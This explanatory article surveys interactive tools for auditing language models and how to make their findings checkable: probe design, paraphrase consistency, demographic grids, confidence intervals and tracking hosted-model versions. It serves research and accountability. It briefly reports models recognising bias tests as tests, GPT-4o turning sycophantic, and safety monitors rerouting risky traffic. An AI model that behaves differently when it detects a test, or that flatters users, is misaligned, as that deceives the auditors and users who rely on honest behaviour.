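# Interactive Auditing Tools for Language Models: How They Work, What They Find and What Makes Their Findings Usable

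## What is an interactive auditing tool for language models?

An interactive auditing tool is software for examining how a language model behaves. A person sends the model an input, reads the output and uses it to choose the next input. The tool records the results and organises them as they accumulate. Many of these tools include their own language model, which suggests inputs, points out likely failures or drafts a report.

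A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Developers can adapt a single model to uses as different as spell-checking and creative writing, which makes it hard to assess the model apart from the setting in which it will run, as Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing Large Language Models*. It is also impossible to list in advance everything that users will type. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, treat the space of possible inputs as effectively unbounded, too large for any fixed pool of auditors to keep up with. Someone therefore has to choose which inputs to test, and keep choosing as the results come in.

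### Audits, evaluations and benchmarks

"Audit" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which Mökander and colleagues adopt, an auditor who is independent of the system's builder systematically gathers evidence about the system and reports the result to the people with a stake in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is stricter still for companies that train the most capable models. It requires a third party with deep access to non-public information to check their systems and practices against standards and verify their claims about safety and security. Park and colleagues use the loose sense, in which auditing is any systematic probing of a system with diverse inputs to uncover its failures. Tool designers mostly use this sense too. The difference matters because a tool cannot make the people using it independent. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that when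 a product team examines its own product, "evaluation" or "assurance" is the better word.

Evaluation is the wider term for any measurement or judgement of a system against a standard, whoever makes it. In red teaming, the tester plays an attacker and tries to make the system fail. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items, given to every model in the same form and scored by fixed rules.

An audit is interactive if each new probe depends on the model's last response. A probe is one prompt, or one turn of a conversation, that tests a hypothesis about the model. Benchmark items, by contrast, stay the same however the model answers. A program that generates ten thousand prompts and scores the answers in a single pass is automated but not interactive, at least until somebody reads the scores and changes the next batch. A human does not have to write every probe. GOAT, an automated attacker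 that Park and colleagues discuss, is interactive because it adapts its strategy as it goes, even with no person in the conversation.

Such tools need only enough access to send inputs to the system and read its outputs, which Diakopoulos treats as the minimum for auditing a model. Mökander and colleagues distinguish governance audits of a company, audits of a model before its release, and audits of the applications that others build on it. A probing tool helps with the last two but reveals little about how a company makes its release decisions.

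### The loop in five steps

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked six researchers with long experience of algorithmic harms to look for errors in a classifier that labels any text as positive or negative. One found that it labelled the sentence "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive. The first step below is what that researcher did next; the other four illustrate how an audit could continue.

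1. Form a hypothesis. The researcher suspected that the classifier would get wrong any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.
2. Write probes. "I got the job, but my father died that week" has the same shape and no wedding in it. "I wasn't invited, but my best friend got married" keeps the wedding and reverses the order. The auditor needs both, since the word "married" might be causing the error all by itself.
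3. Collect responses. The tool sends each probe to the classifier and stores the label beside the text. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so there the auditor would want several samples of each.
4. Judge them. A positive label on the sentence about the father is plainly a failure. The reversed wedding sentence is harder, because readers could fairly disagree about its tone.
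5. Record and revise. If only the sentences that begin happily come back positive, the hypothesis survives and the auditor can narrow it: does "but" matter, or would "and" do the same? If every wedding sentence comes back positive and the job sentence does not, the auditor drops the idea about order and starts again with one about weddings.

An audit produces a finding, which is a claim about the model's behaviour together with the evidence for it. A single odd label is a poor finding. In the same study, another researcher noticed that the model failed on "They give their best effort, but they are always late" and reached much the same hypothesis. The two sentences together make the pattern more believable than either does alone.

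The judging step is harder than its place in the list suggests. Rastogi and colleagues added a third label, "Not Sure", to the usual pass and fail, partly because auditors' idea of the right answer changes as they see more examples. Participants in their later user study used it for cases such as "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier under audit had labelled positive. They were unsure because nobody had specified whether "sentiment" meant the tone of the sentence or the desirability of the situation.

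### Foraging and sensemaking

Most of these designs take their account of human reasoning from research on intelligence analysts. In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published a model of how an analyst gets from raw material to a briefing, and *Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) traces its stages. The analyst gathers outside sources, moves items from them into a "shoebox" and an "evidence file", arranges the evidence in a schema (an organised form that makes conclusions easier to draw), derives a hypothesis and presents it. These stages belong to two loops. In the foraging loop the analyst finds information and sorts it into evidence, and in the sensemaking loop the analyst builds an explanation from that evidence. *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (2021) explains that each loop feeds the other, so drawing up a schema can send the analyst back to reconsider the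 evidence or look for more.

Rastogi and colleagues apply this framework to auditing. Foraging becomes probing the language model for failures, and sensemaking becomes revising one's mental picture of how the model behaves. Unlike an intelligence analyst, who mostly looks for material that already exists, an auditor produces evidence by querying the model. An auditor can therefore test a hunch in seconds, but the audit will miss any failure that nobody thinks to probe for.

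In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the theory to AI systems by studying how data scientists form mental models of what a system has learned. Their framework has four stages. A person first explores the system openly until it does something unexpected (surprise), then sorts tests into meaningful groups (schemas), then forms hypotheses about why a group fails. The last stage is assessment. Later papers describe the stages somewhat differently. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the first stage as collecting instances and outputs, and the last as assessing the hypotheses. Rastogi and colleagues extend assessment to the potential impact of the model as a whole, but they left this stage out of their analysis because their study had not asked participants for it. This is a considerable omission because an audit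 report exists largely to support such a judgement.

The evidence that people work like this is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Cabrera and colleagues built a tool called AIFinnity on their framework and watched 10 data scientists use it to choose an image-captioning model. They report that the workflow reflected the participants' own mental processes. So practitioners recognise the stages, but the study doesn't show that a tool built around them helps people find more failures.

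In *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, Kang and Stasko (2014) write that Pirolli and Card's model explains little about how analysts work in practice. They followed three teams of student analysts through ten-week projects and found that collecting, analysing and writing overlapped throughout. The teams were still collecting in the ninth week. A tool that took auditors through the stages in a fixed order would suit this kind of work badly. Auditors have to be able to go back to gathering evidence after they have begun to explain it.

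Berret and Munzner's deeper objection is that the older models often introduce schemas only after some of the work is done. They argue that people bring unstated schemas with them before they have seen any data. The user study by Rastogi and colleagues is consistent with this. Three participants auditing a sentiment classifier for bias opened the tool to find 13 topic folders already in place, including ability, age and body type. None of them did any open exploration. Each picked a folder and generated tests that belonged in it. Three people is a very small sample, but the effect is plausible because the preset folders reflect assumptions about where the model fails.

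### The target model and the models inside the tool

When an auditing tool itself contains language models, the phrase "the model" becomes ambiguous. Rastogi and colleagues therefore used "model" only for the one under audit and "LLM" (large language model) for the one inside their tool. Newer systems need more terms because they have more parts.

| Term | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | The language model or application under audit | The sentiment classifier in the wedding case |
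| Assistant model | Proposes prompts, flags failures or drafts reports for a human auditor | A model that writes ten sentences about friendship on request |
| Auditor agent | Conducts the conversation with the target by itself, from written instructions | A system with instructions to find out whether the target will help to hide a fraud |
| Judge model | Scores responses or whole transcripts against written criteria | A model that rates each conversation for deception |

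A transcript is the full record of an interaction: the system prompt (the target's standing instructions), the messages, and any calls the target made to outside tools, with their results.

The terms name roles, and one model can fill several of them. In one task, Rastogi and colleagues had participants audit a question-answering bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, which also generated the suggested test questions. All three participants still caught the bot making things up, including the names of restaurants in Seattle. But Park and colleagues warn that automated attackers may reproduce the blind spots of the models they test, a concern that is most obvious when the attacker and target are the same model.

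Their own system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), has four assistants. One proposes probes, another flags candidate failures in the responses, a third drafts the report, and the last combines reports from many sessions for the staff who must act on them. The human auditor makes the final decision about what counts as a failure. With this many components, a note that "the model flagged this response" is useful only if the reader can tell which model it means.

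### What "forensic" means

Writers on auditing use "forensic" loosely, to mean either thorough or carried out after something has gone wrong. Diakopoulos describes audits of the second kind without calling them forensic. They examine a deployed system's past behaviour, sometimes in response to an event such as an accountability proceeding. But timing is a poor test of whether an audit is forensic, because an audit can leave a complete trail or nothing anyone could check, whether it takes place before release or after an accident.

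A more useful definition is that a tool or a record is forensic if it lets another person reconstruct what happened and check it. For the wedding sentence, that person would need the exact text, the version of the classifier, the label it returned, the auditor's verdict, and whether the auditor or an assistant model wrote the sentence. Details like these make up a finding's provenance. A screenshot of the sentence and its label would persuade most people that something was wrong, but it wouldn't let anyone establish what. The party being audited has good reason to challenge such gaps. As Diakopoulos observes, the harder it is to attack the quality of an audit's information, the less room that party has to contest what the information means.

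### From CheckList to auditor agents

The term "algorithm audit" goes back to work by Christian Sandvig and colleagues in 2014 on discrimination by internet platforms. Tools for auditing language models came some years later. Two early examples were released in 2020. CheckList, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, adapted a method from software testing. The user picks a capability, such as handling negation, writes tests for it (often by filling in templates) and runs them. The Language Interpretability Tool, from researchers at Google, let users inspect a model's predictions in a browser, edit an input and immediately see how the prediction changed.

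Both left users to come up with most of the ideas for tests. Rastogi and colleagues say that CheckList has no mechanism for discovering behaviours nobody has thought of yet. AdaTest (2022), by Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, used a language model to propose further tests. AdaTest++ (2023), the tool from the studies above, gave the user more control over what the model proposes. Ribeiro co-authored CheckList, AdaTest, AdaTest++ and the paper by Cabrera and colleagues, which may help explain why so many of these tools share a vocabulary.

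Other interactive auditing tools grew out of efforts to involve the public. Park and colleagues trace these efforts from Twitter's 2021 "bias bounty", which invited outsiders to find problems in the company's image-cropping algorithm, to an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies. Such efforts assume that ordinary users notice failures that experts overlook. WeAudit, a tool for auditing image generators, organized these users' work into six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. HAAC keeps much of that structure and adds an AI agent at the exploring, reflecting and reporting stages. *Vipera* (2025), also for image generators, combines visual guidance with a language model's suggestions about where to look next.

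In all of these, a person still conducts the audit. Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor agent to converse with the target. People use Docent, released the same year by the research organisation Transluce, after a run to work out from the transcripts what happened.

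## How does an auditor turn a suspicion into prompts?

An auditor who suspects that a sentiment classifier labels ordinary statements about immigrants as negative could test thousands of sentences, but has time to look at only a few dozen. Which sentences the auditor chooses limits what they can claim afterwards. Auditors mostly write probes in one of four ways: they type them freely, fill the gaps in a template, reword one question many times, or use each answer to choose the next probe.

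### Four ways to write a probe

Free writing draws on whatever the auditor knows or happens to notice. One participant in the AdaTest++ study by Rastogi and colleagues saw a children's maths textbook nearby and started asking the target arithmetic questions. Probes like these can show that a failure exists but are poor for explaining it, because two sentences that a person makes up on the spot usually differ in several ways at once.

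A template fixes most of the sentence and leaves a gap, as in "My neighbour is a {nationality} nurse". If the label changes when only the nationality changes, the nationality is probably the cause. But a template can miss failures that depend on the fixed words. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) report in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* that a commercial classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A template in the past tense would have missed that failure whatever the auditor put in the gap.

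An auditor can paraphrase a prompt, changing its wording but not its meaning, to test whether the target's answer depends on the phrasing. This test does not show whether any of the answers is right.

With adaptive follow-ups, the auditor keeps whatever moved the target closer to failure and changes it again. One user in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study began with "This is not good", and the classifier gave a confidence of 0 that this was positive. The confidence rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". This method finds failures efficiently but gives little evidence of how common they are, because an auditor who always keeps whatever raises the score can collect a long list of failures from a model that is right almost everywhere else.

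### How AdaTest proposes probes

AdaTest automates most of the work of turning a suspicion into prompts. Its basic unit is a test, which pairs an input with an expectation about the output. The expectation can be loose. For example, the input "I am a racial minority" passes with any label except "negative".

The user starts with a few tests in one topic, and the target may pass all of them. AdaTest copies several (seven by default) into a prompt and has an assistant model, GPT-3 in the original work, continue the list. It chooses these tests partly for variety and partly by failure score, which measures how badly the target did on each one. It tends to put high-scoring tests last, because the end of the prompt influences the assistant's output more. AdaTest then collects 25 to 150 suggestions, runs them through the target and sorts them by failure score. The user reviews the top few, rejects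 the bad ones and files the rest under topics and subtopics. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

In Ribeiro and Lundberg's main example, the starting tests came from a CheckList suite that had found no failures of this kind. The first round of suggestions showed that Microsoft's commercial classifier labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. It also produced "I am tired of being silenced", which counted as a failure only because the test's expectation was wrong. A person had to notice that the sentence really is negative. The user sorted the valid tests into subtopics on race and immigration. The immigration tests were only borderline failures, so the user asked for more suggestions from that subtopic and got clearer failures.

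The assistant doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as a fair share of its top suggestions are valid, because people take much longer to write a good test than to reject a bad one. The Scenario Generator in HAAC divides the work in a similar way.

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested the idea on ten people with a background in machine learning, who had eight minutes for each task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A second study asked 24 people without technical training to find acceptable political statements that a toxicity filter would flag. This group found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an interface in which they wrote everything themselves. They all used the unaided interface first, so practice may account for some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it explains at most a factor of 2.5.

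These are large differences, but auditors can find more failures per minute by continuing to test where they have already found some, and the measure doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour an audit has covered. In the second study, fluent suggestions also did not solve the problem of writing from another group's perspective. Participants wrote some statements on behalf of people with the opposite politics, and outside raters from that side accepted these about half as often as statements written by people who shared the raters' views.

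Tests saved from auditing one model can also reveal failures in another. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran the tests they had developed on Microsoft's model against Google's classifier, most topics produced failures immediately. The saved immigration tests revealed none, but one round of new suggestions turned up "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's classifier labelled as negative.

### What AdaTest++ changed

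AdaTest gave users little control over where to look. Its assistant produced tests "similar" to the saved ones, and users couldn't see what it treated as similar or ask for something different. They also had to think of the starting tests themselves. Rastogi and colleagues added a text box for requests in ordinary language, such as "Write sentences about friendship".

AdaTest++ also adds an overview of the test folders, which AdaTest lacked. It keeps a tree of topics on the screen, with the number of passing tests in green and failing tests in red, so that an auditor can see which topics have few tests and which have many failures. The "Not Sure" label sends doubtful tests to a separate folder, where the auditor can review them together. One user told a question-answering bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot correctly answered 32 but did not correct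 the two false statements, so neither "pass" nor "fail" describes the result well.

A request box is most useful to people who already know what to request, so Rastogi and colleagues wrote five reusable request templates based on the habits of the six experienced researchers they had watched.

| Request to the assistant model | Example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| A test in a given style that refers to a given feature | A stereotype about religion | Searching an area the auditor already suspects |
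| A test that uses a given phrase in a given style, with an example to copy | A neutral news item containing "female priests" | Describing a test that is hard to specify in general terms |
| A test that fits a sentence with a gap | "{pronoun} was a {profession}" | Checking a hypothesis |
| More tests like the ones the auditor has selected | Variations on two failing sentences | Finding out whether a failure repeats |
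| A list of the kinds of test in an area | A list of ethnicities | Finding topics the auditor hasn't thought of |

The requests reflect two strategies. The researchers often began with what they already knew. One recalled that models handle negation badly, and another asked for controversial topics from Reddit. After finding a failure, they tried to explain it, and the sentence with a gap suits that stage best. *Supporting Human-LLM collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, 2023), a summary for general readers, gives a film-review version: "the movie was as {positive adjective} as {something unpleasant or boring}". The assistant can then write many sarcastic reviews with phrases such as "as thrilling as watching paint dry".

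### From one failure to a template

One of the six experts, working on a classifier for employee reviews, first requested clearly positive and clearly negative statements and found no failures. The expert then asked for milder statements to make the test harder. The classifier's failure on "They give their best effort, but they are always late" led the expert to hypothesize that a happy opening outweighs an unhappy ending.

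The expert turned this into a template: "The employee gives their best effort but {insert slightly negative attribute of employee}". The assistant might fill the gap with "misses deadlines", "ignores emails" or "argues with customers". If the classifier labels nearly all of the resulting sentences as positive, lateness was not the cause.

The template can't test the rest of the hypothesis, because the praise comes first in every sentence. The following table adds two templates to the expert's own. With five faults in each of the three, the auditor needs only fifteen probes.

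| Template | Label if the opening dominates | What a different label would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gives their best effort but {fault} | Positive | The first failure was a fluke, or had to do with lateness |
| {Fault} but gives their best effort | Negative | The phrase "best effort" makes a sentence positive wherever it stands |
| {Fault} | Negative | The classifier doesn't recognise the fault as a criticism |

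The wording of the blank matters too. An assistant that takes "slightly negative" literally may write "gives their best effort but talks a lot at lunch". That review isn't clearly negative, so a positive label would be correct. The auditor has to remove such sentences or mark them "Not Sure" before counting anything.

### What six practitioners found

Rastogi and colleagues then gave AdaTest++ to six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Three audited Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier for bias and three audited the GPT-3 question-answering bot. Each worked unsupervised for 30 minutes. On average they produced 1.67 tests a minute, about half of which (0.83 a minute) were failures. Together they covered 26 topics.

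The assistant model wrote 80% of the tests that failed in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task. The average number of failures per person from each source varied a good deal between the tasks.

| Who or what wrote the failing test | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| The assistant, imitating saved tests | 11.6 | 5 |
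| The assistant, from a request for a style, feature or phrase | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| The assistant, from a sentence with a gap | 0 | 6 |

Giving the assistant a sentence with a gap produced no failures in the sentiment task, probably because the preset topic folders there led participants to ask for tests by topic. One participant suspected that the classifier treated any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. A request for sentences that explain something and mention a person's criminal history yielded eight failures. In the other task, participants had to work out their own patterns, and the sentence with a gap produced more failures than any other use of the assistant. One participant asked for questions beginning "Please show me proof that", completed first with true statements and then with false ones. The bot answered these unreliably and once denied that there was any scientific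 proof of a round Earth.

Several participants looked only for evidence that they were right. One requested sentences showing bias against Mormons but not neutral sentences about them, which would have shown whether the word alone was enough to trigger a negative label. Two others, who were testing arithmetic, didn't save the questions the bot got right. Leaving out correct answers also makes a topic look worse in the topic tree than it is.

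One-sided tests do further damage if a developer trains on them. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a classifier on tests where the correct answer was always "not negative". Afterwards it often labelled strong opinions about immigration, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. They had to run the testing loop again to catch the new error.

The study is evidence that people who don't research algorithmic harm can use AdaTest++ to find plausible failures quickly, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AdaTest++ works better than AdaTest. In earlier studies, users found 0.6 to 2 failures a minute with AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList, but they had easier tasks, with a set topic and some starting tests. Only three people did each task, so one fast worker can shift an average. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and some of the failures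 they reported are debatable, such as the bot's opinion that the best band is "probably Radiohead".

Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the benefit of each new component would take further quantitative work. We also can't learn much about current systems from their results, because they tested a classifier and a GPT-3 bot that answered single questions and failed at sums about apples. Half an hour of one-line probes may reveal little about a system that answers such questions correctly and goes wrong only in a long conversation.

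### One question in many wordings

Auditors can test a classifier against a clear expectation, but they often don't know the right answer to a question they ask a chatbot. *AuditLLM* (Amirizaniani, Martin and colleagues, 2024) is designed to get round this by comparing the target's answers with each other. The user types one question, such as how many neurons the human brain has. An assistant model writes five versions that should keep the intent but sound as if different people were asking. The user picks the most useful ones and the target answers them. AuditLLM then calculates how similar in meaning the answers' sentences are and highlights those that score at least 60%. In batch mode, it does the same for a spreadsheet of questions.

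Low similarity is a reason to look more closely, but it has several possible causes. Amirizaniani and colleagues acknowledge that the target may give different answers to exactly the same question. They ran the targets at a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness to the output. An auditor therefore has to repeat the original wording several times before attributing a difference to the paraphrase. High similarity is ambiguous too, because two sentences that disagree only about the number of neurons may well score as close in meaning.

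Their proposal for comparing models is harder to defend. They took questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions, and plotted how similar each group of probes was to the original question against how similar the target's responses were to the reference answer. They write that a well-balanced model should produce a line at 45 degrees and that a steeper line means more consistency. But a model that gave the same correct answer to every wording would produce a flat line. The slope mostly measures how much the answers depend on the wording, so an auditor should treat a steep line as a warning sign.

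Paraphrases need checking, because a small change of meaning can justify a different answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used three filters. They discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original, had a language model check that both versions asked for exactly the same information, and used a second kind of model to test whether each version logically implied the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent, depending on the dataset. The target models answered with randomness turned off, so their answers would not vary when the same question was repeated.

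Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings. The average hides this because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another in only two. Its average accuracy is 75%. If a question counts only when the model answers every wording correctly, the score is 50%, and if one correct answer is enough, it is 100%. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the last two figures the reliability gap. The newest models they tested were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the method still applies.

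A model can answer consistently across paraphrases and still be wrong. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), less capable models tended to be more consistent even though they were often wrong. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. That is reassuring about larger models in general, but it doesn't help an auditor check one suspicious answer.

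In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated, in substance, in all 15 further samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of these self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that relies on disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The low scores are almost inevitable, since self-consistent errors produce no disagreement to detect. Tan and colleagues sampled the same question repeatedly instead of rewording it, but AuditLLM can miss such errors too, because it reports good agreement if the target repeats a misconception in every wording.

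The auditor can compare the answer with a reliable source or, if none is available, put the question to a different model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Two models can still share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a reference answer.

### Changing one factor at a time

To test a suspicion of unequal treatment, an auditor needs prompts that differ in only one respect. Auditomatic's *Audit-O-Matic, a no-code web app for auditing Large Language Models* describes a tool for this purpose. Without programming, the user writes a prompt with placeholder variables, runs it on several models and looks for patterns in the results. Requests go directly from the user's computer to the model's provider, so Auditomatic's makers never see the data.

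An auditor could use the template "{name} earns £{income} a month and wants to rent this flat. Rate the application from 1 to 5." Combining two names with two incomes makes four prompts. The ratings in this grid are invented.

| | £2,000 | £3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Baker | 3 | 5 |
| Keisha Robinson | 3 | 4 |

Only the name changes within a column, and only the income changes within a row. Emily and Keisha get the same score at £2,000, but Keisha's is a point lower at £3,000. An auditor who tried only the lower income would have found no difference. One who compared Emily at £3,000 with Keisha at £2,000 would have found a two-point gap but couldn't have told how much of it was due to the name.

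A real audit would need many more names, since any one name may carry associations with class or age as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, combined 40 names with 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave these to five current models, which rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

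Even so, Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false effect. When they reran some of the hiring prompts with different instructions, the results seemed to shift by 0.32 against Black applicants. But the Black and White names had ended up on different applications, much as Emily and Keisha had different incomes. The shift shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

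Being listed first also improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable with any demographic difference in the rankings. An auditor who always lists the same group first would mistake this effect for favouritism. Putting each group in each position equally often avoids the problem.

Side-by-side comparisons can also produce uninformative ties. When the four applications were identical apart from names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Researchers call this recognition that a prompt is a test evaluation awareness. The ties aren't evidence that the models were fair or that they were hiding a preference, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby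 or a neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by varying the quality of the applications and balancing the names across them. The models then mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of their descriptions.

A grid that turns up no difference may be too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested theirs by planting known differences in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the earlier study they were checking was 0.067. They could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring only after adding 12,000 ranking slots, and they could not rule it out in lending or triage.

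## How are responses collected, judged and recorded so that others can check a finding?

Suppose an auditor asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the chatbot says yes. This advice is dangerous because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The auditor knows that the chatbot can give this answer, but not how often it does or whether anyone else would get the same answer tomorrow.

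A language model writes a response one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a warning one time and reassurance the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, although small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change an answer. If the pharmacy runs its chatbot at a higher temperature, an auditor who tests at zero is also not testing the chatbot as customers use it.

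### How often does it fail?

The auditor sends the question 20 times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and gets the dangerous answer three times. That is a failure rate of 15%, but 20 runs are too few to pin the rate down. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, contains every true rate *p* for which an observed rate of 15% would not be surprising:

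|0.15 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 20)

Solving this for *p* gives a range of about 5% to 36% for how often the chatbot might give dangerous advice.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, which replaces *p* on the right-hand side with the observed 0.15. Here it gives a lower limit below zero, which is impossible. It does worse when the auditor sees no failures, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0%.

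| Failures | Runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

A chatbot that fails one time in seven could still get through twenty runs without a failure. Ten times as many runs make the confidence interval for the failure rate only about three times narrower.

The interval applies only to this question, with this wording and these settings. An auditor who wants to make a claim about drug interactions in general needs many different questions rather than a few repeated ones. If the auditor ran five questions 20 times each and used 100 as the sample size in the formula, the result would look far more precise than it is, because responses to the same question tend to be similar.

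### Exploring and confirming

Suppose an auditor runs 200 questions about drug combinations 10 times each, and every question has a true failure rate of 5%. Most will fail once or not at all. Each question has about a 1.15% chance of failing three or more times, so on average about two of the 200 will do so by luck, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one will. Those questions will seem to fail at least 30% of the time, and the auditor, who is looking for failures, will pick them out.

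Auditors can estimate how often each chosen question fails by running it again on fresh samples. In 40 new runs, a question with a true failure rate of 5% should fail about twice, and one with a true failure rate of 30% about 12 times. The 95% Wilson intervals for those two results are 1% to 17% and 18% to 45%, so 40 runs will often be enough to tell the two questions apart.

The final count has to exclude the original 10 runs. The auditor chose the question because of its failures in those runs, so they are poor evidence of its true failure rate. If a question failed three times in the first 10 runs and twice in the next 40, pooling them would give a rate of 10%, double the 5% in the new runs alone.

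Before the second round, the auditor should write down the exact prompt, the number of runs and the definition of a failure. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to stop as soon as the third failure appears, or to count a doubtful answer as a failure when they would have passed it the day before. The report should also mention all 200 questions, since a reader who sees only two of them can't judge how much luck was involved.

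Tools that sort results by failure score automatically select the prompts that scored highest. This did little harm with AdaTest's original targets, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time. A chatbot's responses to the same prompt can vary, so some prompts will reach the top of the list by chance.

A question whose rate of dangerous answers falls back to 5% may still belong in the report, because one dangerous answer in 20 is a serious problem for a pharmacy. But the auditor shouldn't present that question as worse than the other 199.

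### Which system gave the answer?

The pharmacy's chatbot is more than a language model. Its system prompt may tell it to refer medical questions to a pharmacist, or to keep customers happy, and it may look up drug interactions in a database before it answers. An auditor who puts the same question directly to the underlying model is testing a different system, which could be safer or more dangerous than the chatbot. To find out whether the system prompt causes the bad advice, the auditor needs to ask the question with and without the prompt and keep everything else the same. An outsider who can only use the public chatbot can report the failure but usually can't tell what caused it.

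A model's name doesn't identify exactly which model answered. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast hosted models with ordinary software, where a security report can identify the exact file it describes. A hosted model's public name only directs a request to a service. The provider can change the model's weights, standing instructions, safety filters or hardware without changing the name.

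In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model's name never changed, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. After reports emerged in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, regulators in several places took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem.

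Any claim about a hosted model has two parts. The first is that a particular configuration behaved a certain way when somebody tested it. The second is that other people who use the same model name will reach that configuration. An audit can be right about the first even if nobody can establish the second.

Providers give auditors some help in identifying the configuration behind a response, but not enough. OpenAI attaches a code called a "system fingerprint" that is meant to do this. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of it, covering six model names over two months, and concluded that none of the services was stable enough to rely on, including those with a fixed date in the name. When the fingerprint changes, the model may still behave the same, but an auditor can't assume so.

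Other researchers look for changes from the outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers asked each service for a single piece of text and the probabilities behind it, and watched for shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services but have not confirmed them. When they contacted providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

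A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which no single response would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a statistical test for this. The test measures how likely each returned text would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the texts that still look too unlikely. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the responses, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 experimental settings. But the tester must run a copy of the claimed model locally, which rules out most leading commercial models.

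To check whether a model changed during an audit, an auditor can at least run a small set of control prompts at the start and end and compare the results. This might catch an accidental change, but it would not catch a new version that the provider had tuned to answer the expected prompts as before, a threat that Ristea and Mavroudis describe. It therefore makes sense to keep the control prompts private.

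Some switches between models are deliberate and documented. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can arrange to retry it on another Claude model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors reroute high-risk traffic from the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks.

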